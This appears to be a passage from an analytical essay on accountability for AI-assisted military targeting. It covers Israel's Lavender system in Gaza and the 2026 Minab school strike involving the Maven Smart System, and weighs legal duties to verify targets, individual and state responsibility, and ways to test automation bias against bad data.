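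Part of the objection still holds. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the laws of war are applied to one attack at a time, which reveals almost nothing about the total harm once an army produces targets by the thousand. Everyone in the chain could defend their own decision without anyone having to defend the total. Kingsley reports that an order of 8 October capped the number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day, and that commanders removed the cap two days later. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers might have read even that cap as a quota. Whoever removed it seems the right person to ask about the total. But Kingsley also found that the army routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes or to punish wrongdoing, so there was mostly no forum in which to ask. The army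 says that it examines exceptional incidents thoroughly.

### Research without access

No independent researcher has reported observing and recording conversations in an Israeli target centre, as Hutchins did with sailors on a ship's bridge. The Post notes that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody outside the army can fully check the reported claims unless the army opens its systems.

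Anonymous testimony is evidence, but agreement between reports may be weaker confirmation than it seems. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) describes a film based on testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel. One of the film's directors, Yuval Abraham, also wrote +972's Lavender report. Readers cannot tell how many sources spoke to more than one outlet. Soldiers who volunteer to talk may also be unusually troubled by what they did, or keen to blame the software or their superiors.

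Secrecy affects some kinds of evidence more than others. Orders leave documents, and the Times checked those it saw with officers who knew their content, but an analyst's spoken doubts about a name leave no record. The later reporting may stress commanders' thresholds partly because they are the easiest part of the system to document.

Even full access might not reveal how often Lavender was wrong about the people who died. Eleven officers told the Times that the army rarely tried to count civilian deaths in its reviews after strikes, so it may not have the data. Researchers could learn more from exercises in armed forces that agree to be observed. They could plant known errors in a target list, vary the cutoff and the daily quota between units, and record whether anyone noticed the errors and at which handover.

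## The Minab school strike, 2026: law and accountability when many people contribute

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In Gaza, according to +972, officers knew that their list contained wrong names, but no published evidence shows that anyone who planned the Minab strike knew the building was a school. An American analyst had identified it as one years earlier, but the information apparently never reached the planners. Lawyers and political theorists have frameworks for judging such cases, in which many people contribute to a harm and each can blame someone else.

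### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for finding targets and planning strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, worked on software that helped analysts search large amounts of video. It left in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can now plan a strike in minutes rather than hours or days by clicking and dragging in a single program.

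*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Claude, the Anthropic language model at the centre of that month's contract dispute. The Decoder cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) cautions against attributing the campaign to Claude, because the model is only one part of a larger system.

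It is also unclear what "suggested" means in the figure of 1,000 suggested targets. Officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The software may have found new targets or mostly ranked old ones.

### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the building gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Air Force Times notes that the school also had its own website. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school*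 (2026) reproduces a satellite image from December 2025 that shows people standing in front of the building.

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* quotes an unnamed US official who said that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as 2019. That finding never reached the people who developed the target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes this to a missed note and computer systems that did not exchange data. The Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, reportedly took the coordinates from that entry without checking newer images.

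Other sources describe the listing differently. One person told reporters that the building was on the target list as a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Another said that an arms depot in the same area was a target, and did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building. If someone had classified the school as a factory, investigators would need to ask what evidence supported that classification. If the missile was meant for the depot, the database entry for the school may have had nothing to do with the strike.

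Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and teachers in Minab called parents to collect their children. Amnesty International's imagery shows the school still standing at 10:23, and Just Security puts the strike before 10:45. Just Security says three missiles hit the compound, but the Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school.

Doctors at the local hospital estimated that evening that they had at least 108 bodies. Iranian state media later reported 168 deaths, and some reports citing them give 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. The most reliable count is probably from Airwars, a London research group, which identified 157 of the dead by name. They include 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 members of staff. Airwars puts the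 total at no more than 168.

Staff cuts may have removed a late chance to catch the error. In late 2022, at the direction of Congress, the Pentagon created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later reduced it sharply. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told Associated Press that this stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, but he also said people in the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date. The analyst's discovery had gone unused for about six years before Hegseth took office, so the cuts did not create the error. Nobody knows whether the office would have found this school in time.

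### People, data or software

Early accounts blamed people. Semafor's sources said human reviewers had worked from outdated information. Unless they compared old and new satellite photographs, the reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the whole site was military. Just Security also reported in March that officials thought a fault in AI-assisted software was unlikely.

In September, Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, summarises the review's findings as flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates this, because the Pentagon had published no findings and overreliance on AI was one of four factors. *Petraeus Says He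 Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site as a target.

The two accounts can both be right, since people are the ones who over-rely on software. How much Maven contributed to the error depends on what its recommendation consisted of. If Maven took the old entry from the database and ranked it, the software repeated a human error, and Just Security's worry is that it gave the entry "a false aura of analytical confidence". If planners had not considered the building until Maven proposed it, the software contributed much more. People can also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, American planners working partly from an outdated map bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people.

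PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) says that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets was outdated. PressTV is Iranian state television and a weak source for anything that embarrasses Washington, though it attributes this claim to CNN. If the claim is true, people rejected a correct computer warning, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

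### The duty to verify

In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) ask whether the strike broke the law of armed conflict. They discuss American accountability separately in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Separating these questions is useful because a state can break a rule without any of its soldiers committing a crime.

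The first legal question is whether the building was a civilian object. A school in use is one, and if there is any doubt, the law presumes that the school is civilian. The second question is what the attackers did to check. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not joined the treaty, but lawyers widely regard this rule as binding on every state.

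"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time and resources available. A ship's captain who has seven minutes is required to do less than a headquarters that has months. The school could not move, the headquarters had access to satellite images, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. If comparing an old photograph of a target with a new one takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 1,000 hours, which 25 analysts could do in one working week.

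The time since an entry was last checked also matters. If one military building in 500 passes into civilian use each year, a list of 1,000 entries that nobody has checked for ten years will contain about 20 civilian buildings, compared with about two if analysts checked every entry within the past year. A headquarters with too few analysts could therefore have started with the entries that had gone unchecked the longest.

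The planners had a heavy workload, but the attackers had created it themselves, and the law does not let them shorten the check because they want a longer list. The Washington Post reported that the intelligence on each target ran to many documents, and that staff added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war. *UN mission finds grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible. On the published facts, that conclusion is hard to dispute if the building really was on the target list.

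Armed forces can still be lenient when they apply the standard to themselves. In March 2017 the US-led coalition bombed a school in Mansourah, Syria, where displaced families were living, and killed dozens of civilians. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the American inquiry found that "all feasible precautions were taken".

### An honest mistake

Senator John Kennedy called the Minab strike a mistake and said Americans would never do such a thing on purpose. Lawfare replies that a mistake in choosing the target does not remove responsibility, especially if the armed forces had let their no-strike lists go out of date.

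The American view of the law is more tolerant of mistakes than some others. Just Security explains that, under this view, an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believes that a target is military has complied with the rule of distinction, even if the belief is false. The belief at Minab was probably honest, but whether it was reasonable depends on what each person could be expected to check. A sailor who launched a missile at coordinates from headquarters had little reason to question them, but a targeting officer whose job included confirming that the entry was current had good reason to. The officer's defence of honest mistake therefore depends on whether they fulfilled their duty to verify.

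The same entry also undermined the other legal checks. Planners who thought the building was part of a base would have expected few or no civilian deaths there, so the strike would have passed the proportionality test. A military lawyer who read the same entry would have approved the strike.

If the missile was instead meant for the arms depot, the planners chose a lawful target. They would still have to show that they had considered the school as a nearby civilian building and chosen a weapon and a time of day that limited the danger to it. Attacking on a school morning would be hard to justify if they knew the school was there, and if they didn't, investigators would again have to ask what they had checked.

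The later missiles raise a separate issue because attackers must call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Just Security asks whether anyone reviewed the first impact before the others followed. Its question is based partly on reports that the school phoned parents between the strikes, but the Associated Press reports that the calls came before the first explosion. The launch times and any images that reached the headquarters would be better evidence of whether a review took place than either account of the calls.

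### When a mistake becomes a crime

Criminal liability depends on what a particular person knew. A negligent officer fails to notice a risk that a careful officer would have noticed, while a reckless officer notices a serious risk and takes it anyway. Amnesty International USA makes a similar distinction, calling the strike a "shameful intelligence failure" at best, and reckless if American forces knew that a school was next to the base and attacked without taking precautions.

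Courts and governments disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić of terrorising Sarajevo. It held that attacking civilians recklessly counts as attacking them "wilfully", but that negligence is not enough. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Central Command took a similar view after an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. It disciplined 16 people but said that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

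American military law also has a lesser charge, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which Just Security considers more realistic. It requires only negligence. The table applies these standards to three hypothetical officers who approved the target.

| What the officer knew | Duty to verify | War crime on the *Galić* reading | War crime under the Rome Statute | Dereliction of duty |
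|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notice that the entry was ten years old | Breached | No | No | Yes |
| Saw a warning about this entry and approved it anyway | Breached | Possibly | Probably not | Yes |
| Knew that the building was a school | Breached | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reported database warnings are therefore important evidence, but how much they prove depends on their wording. Anyone who dismissed a warning that this entry conflicted with recent imagery would fall in the middle row. A general notice that much of the database was old would prove less about any one building.

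A list's error rate could prove more about whoever approved the whole list than about an officer who approved one strike. If each of 1,000 old entries has a 2% chance of being a civilian building, the officer takes a small risk, but a commander who approves all of them without further checks can be practically certain that at least one is civilian. Criminal courts usually ask about a particular attack, so they might not convict the commander on this basis. But it would be odd for the law to judge the junior officer and ignore the person who accepted the larger risk.

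Beyond a failure to verify, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes the finding as a reckless failure of verification and thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the war-crimes reasoning, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in Iran.

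An indiscriminate attack, such as rockets fired into a city, is in its central meaning one that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective. The charge therefore seems hard to apply to a cruise missile aimed at a particular building. The mission's defenders can answer that an attacker who does not find out what a building is has not directed the attack at a *military* objective. This is plausible if the attacker knew that the information was unreliable, but if the attacker did not notice, it would turn negligence into a war crime. The mission could not tell which was the case because the US government did not reply to its requests for information.

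### Commanders and ministers

A commander who approves a strike has a personal duty to verify the target. Separately, under command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes their subordinates commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. Just Security presents the stricter civilian test as if it applied to everyone, which makes a case against a military commander look harder to prove than it is.

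The greater obstacle is that command responsibility applies only when subordinates have committed a crime. If every subordinate was merely negligent, nobody committed a war crime, and the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one. The court also has no obvious jurisdiction, because neither Iran nor the United States has joined it.

A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible for the Belgrade bombing, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. Central Command's leaders could likewise argue that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave them wrong information. That argument is weaker if someone warned them that the information was old.

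### The responsibility of states

State responsibility avoids most of these difficulties. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of all its organs, including soldiers who exceed their orders, so nobody has to identify the guilty officer. The Defense Intelligence Agency, Central Command and the analyst who spotted the school all belonged to the same state, so the United States cannot excuse itself by saying that its offices failed to share information. It could argue only that sharing the information was not feasible.

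A state that breaks the law must investigate and make reparation, which can mean compensation, rebuilding or an apology. After bombing China's embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The Geneva Centre's *Urgent Debate on the Protection of Children and Education Institutions* (2026) calls for a prompt and impartial investigation and for reparations that include rebuilding schools.

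Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, raises the question of why Iran put a school beside a military facility. States must keep civilians away from likely targets as far as feasible, so Iran may have broken that rule. Even if it did, the United States still had its own duty to verify.

The weakness of state responsibility is that there is no court to hear the case. Iran took the *Vincennes* case to the International Court of Justice, but the United States has since ended the 1955 treaty with Iran, which was one basis for the case, and it does not accept the court's general jurisdiction. The Human Rights Council can discuss the UN mission's report, but according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission cannot bring criminal cases.

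Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law cannot give the public quick clarity after an attack that kills civilians. That is true of individual guilt, which depends on secret facts about what people knew, but less true of whether the state met its duty to verify the target. Anyone with internet access could see that the building was a school, so outsiders can judge much of that question without the Pentagon's files.

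### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled little. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that treats an official who objected the same as one who caused the harm.

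Thompson proposed judging each official separately by asking whether they contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Ignorance is an excuse only if the official was not at fault for it. An official who did not foresee the particular harm can still be responsible if they should have realised that mistakes of that kind were likely.

The test gives different results for different people involved in the Minab strike. The analyst who recorded the school seems to have done the job, unless it included making sure that others heard about it. Whoever maintained the database contributed by leaving an old entry in place, and the targeting officers by not checking it, though overwhelming workloads would partly excuse the officers. Hegseth probably knew nothing about this building, but that would not settle whether he was responsible. If it was common knowledge in the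 Pentagon that the no-strike lists were outdated, he should have realised that mistakes of this kind were likely, since he had cut the staff responsible for the lists.

Supporters of the cuts can cite critics of the Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, who, Newswav reports, thought that the armed forces already applied the laws of war in their planning and that the plan's extra reviews hampered them. If so, the ordinary targeting process should have caught the error. It didn't, which weakens the argument, although one failure cannot show how often the process works.

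Having many reviewers can also make each one less careful. Suppose four people each have an independent 80% chance of noticing an outdated entry. All four would miss it only once in 625 times. If the last three assume the first has checked, and look only at the entry itself, they add nothing and the error gets through one time in five. Everyone in the chain may still believe that four people have approved the target.

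Thompson's approach needs detailed evidence about each person, which outsiders rarely have. It can also produce a long list of small faults that seem too minor for such a large harm. In later work he proposed making particular officials responsible in advance for designing and repairing the organisation. At Minab, that would mean naming one person who is accountable whenever information about a protected building fails to reach the people choosing targets.

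### The moral crumple zone

Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

If the idea is right, discipline after Minab will fall on mid-level targeting staff. What happened after Belgrade gives this prediction some support, since the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six other people, and nobody faced trial. Article 92 also makes this outcome more likely because a prosecutor has to tie the failure to a specific person, and it is much easier to show that a captain did not open a file than that several administrations neglected a database.

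Early claims that humans, not AI, were to blame also fit the pattern, as does retired general David Petraeus's remark in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person may have had less information about the building than anyone could have found online. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

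Blame can also move the other way. Saying that the staff relied too much on AI makes the decision to field the software, or to cut the analysts, look like a technical problem. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg may have wanted that effect, or may simply have reported what the review found.

Critics can fairly object that nearly any punishment of an operator can be described as a crumple zone. Testing the idea requires comparing how much control people had with how much blame they received. If the Pentagon disciplined only people who had the time, information and authority to correct the entry, the prediction would be wrong, even if those people were junior.

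### Who has explained what, and to whom

The table applies Bovens's test of accountability to the main participants.

| Actor | What the actor would have to explain | Possible forum | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who identified the school | Where the note went and who could read it | The Pentagon's inquiry | Probably none |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Why the entry stayed unchanged for about ten years | The defence secretary, Congress | Discipline, a new director, less money |
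| Central Command | Why staff used the entry without newer images | The Pentagon's inquiry, Congress, a court martial | Reprimand, dismissal, prison |
| Palantir | What Maven checked, and what Palantir told its users about this | The Pentagon as customer, Congress | Loss of contracts |
| Defence secretary | Why he cut the staff who updated no-strike lists | The president, Congress | Dismissal, impeachment |

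Palantir is the hardest of these for outsiders to hold accountable. In 1988 the US Supreme Court largely protected military suppliers from lawsuits over designs the government had approved, if the supplier had disclosed the dangers it knew about. In remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, presented the Iran campaign as the first large-scale combat operation driven by AI. A supplier that takes credit for the campaign can reasonably expect questions about the campaign's failures. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

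The only forum known to have received a substantial explanation so far is inside the Pentagon. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Central Command commissioned the investigation and was reviewing its findings in the summer, so a headquarters was examining its own chain of command, as with the *Vincennes*. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

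Congress has received very little information about the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth has said only that he will release them at an appropriate time. President Trump has said at different times that Iran did it, that "mistakes are made" and that he did not think the United States did it. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

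An explanation of the Minab strike would not guarantee that anyone is punished. Within a month of the August 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and described what had gone wrong, but it punished nobody. The families in Minab have received no explanation, and nobody has been punished. ProPublica quotes Bryant as saying there is "zero accountability".

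### Telling automation bias from bad data

Bloomberg's account raises the possibility that staff missed the problem because Maven did not flag it, which would be automation bias. A plain data failure would look the same from outside, since in both cases staff accept a wrong entry and a missile hits a school. The difference is that with automation bias, staff would have checked the entry if they had been working without Maven.

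A saved copy of the screen at the moment of approval would be the most useful record. If Maven did not display the age of the entry, staff did not overlook it, and the fault lies with the design or the data. If the date was visible, access logs could show whether anyone opened the underlying file. Investigators could use logs of dismissed warnings to check the claim in CNN's report, and to see whether the person who dismissed them had read them or had clicked through hundreds that day.

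Training material and contracts matter as much as the logs. Suppose Palantir or the Pentagon had told staff that Maven compared database entries with recent imagery when it did not. Staff who relied on that assurance would have acted reasonably, and whoever gave it would be accountable. If staff were instead told in the manual that Maven made no such comparison and still skipped the check, automation bias becomes a more likely explanation.

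Requests for new imagery would give the best statistical evidence. Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for a comparison of photographs at Minab. Investigators could count how often staff requested such a comparison for entries more than five years old, before and after their unit adopted Maven. A fall from 40% to 5%, for example, would suggest that people had begun relying on the software to do the check. The fall could also reflect the rush before the war or the loss of analysts, so investigators would need to compare weeks with similar workloads and staffing.

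The Pentagon could separate these causes more clearly by running an exercise. It could give several targeting teams the same list, including ten former military buildings that are now schools or clinics. Half the teams, chosen at random, would use Maven, and the other half would search the database directly. Varying the time allowed would show how much of any difference came from haste. If both groups missed the same buildings, correcting the database would do more good than buying better software or retraining its users.
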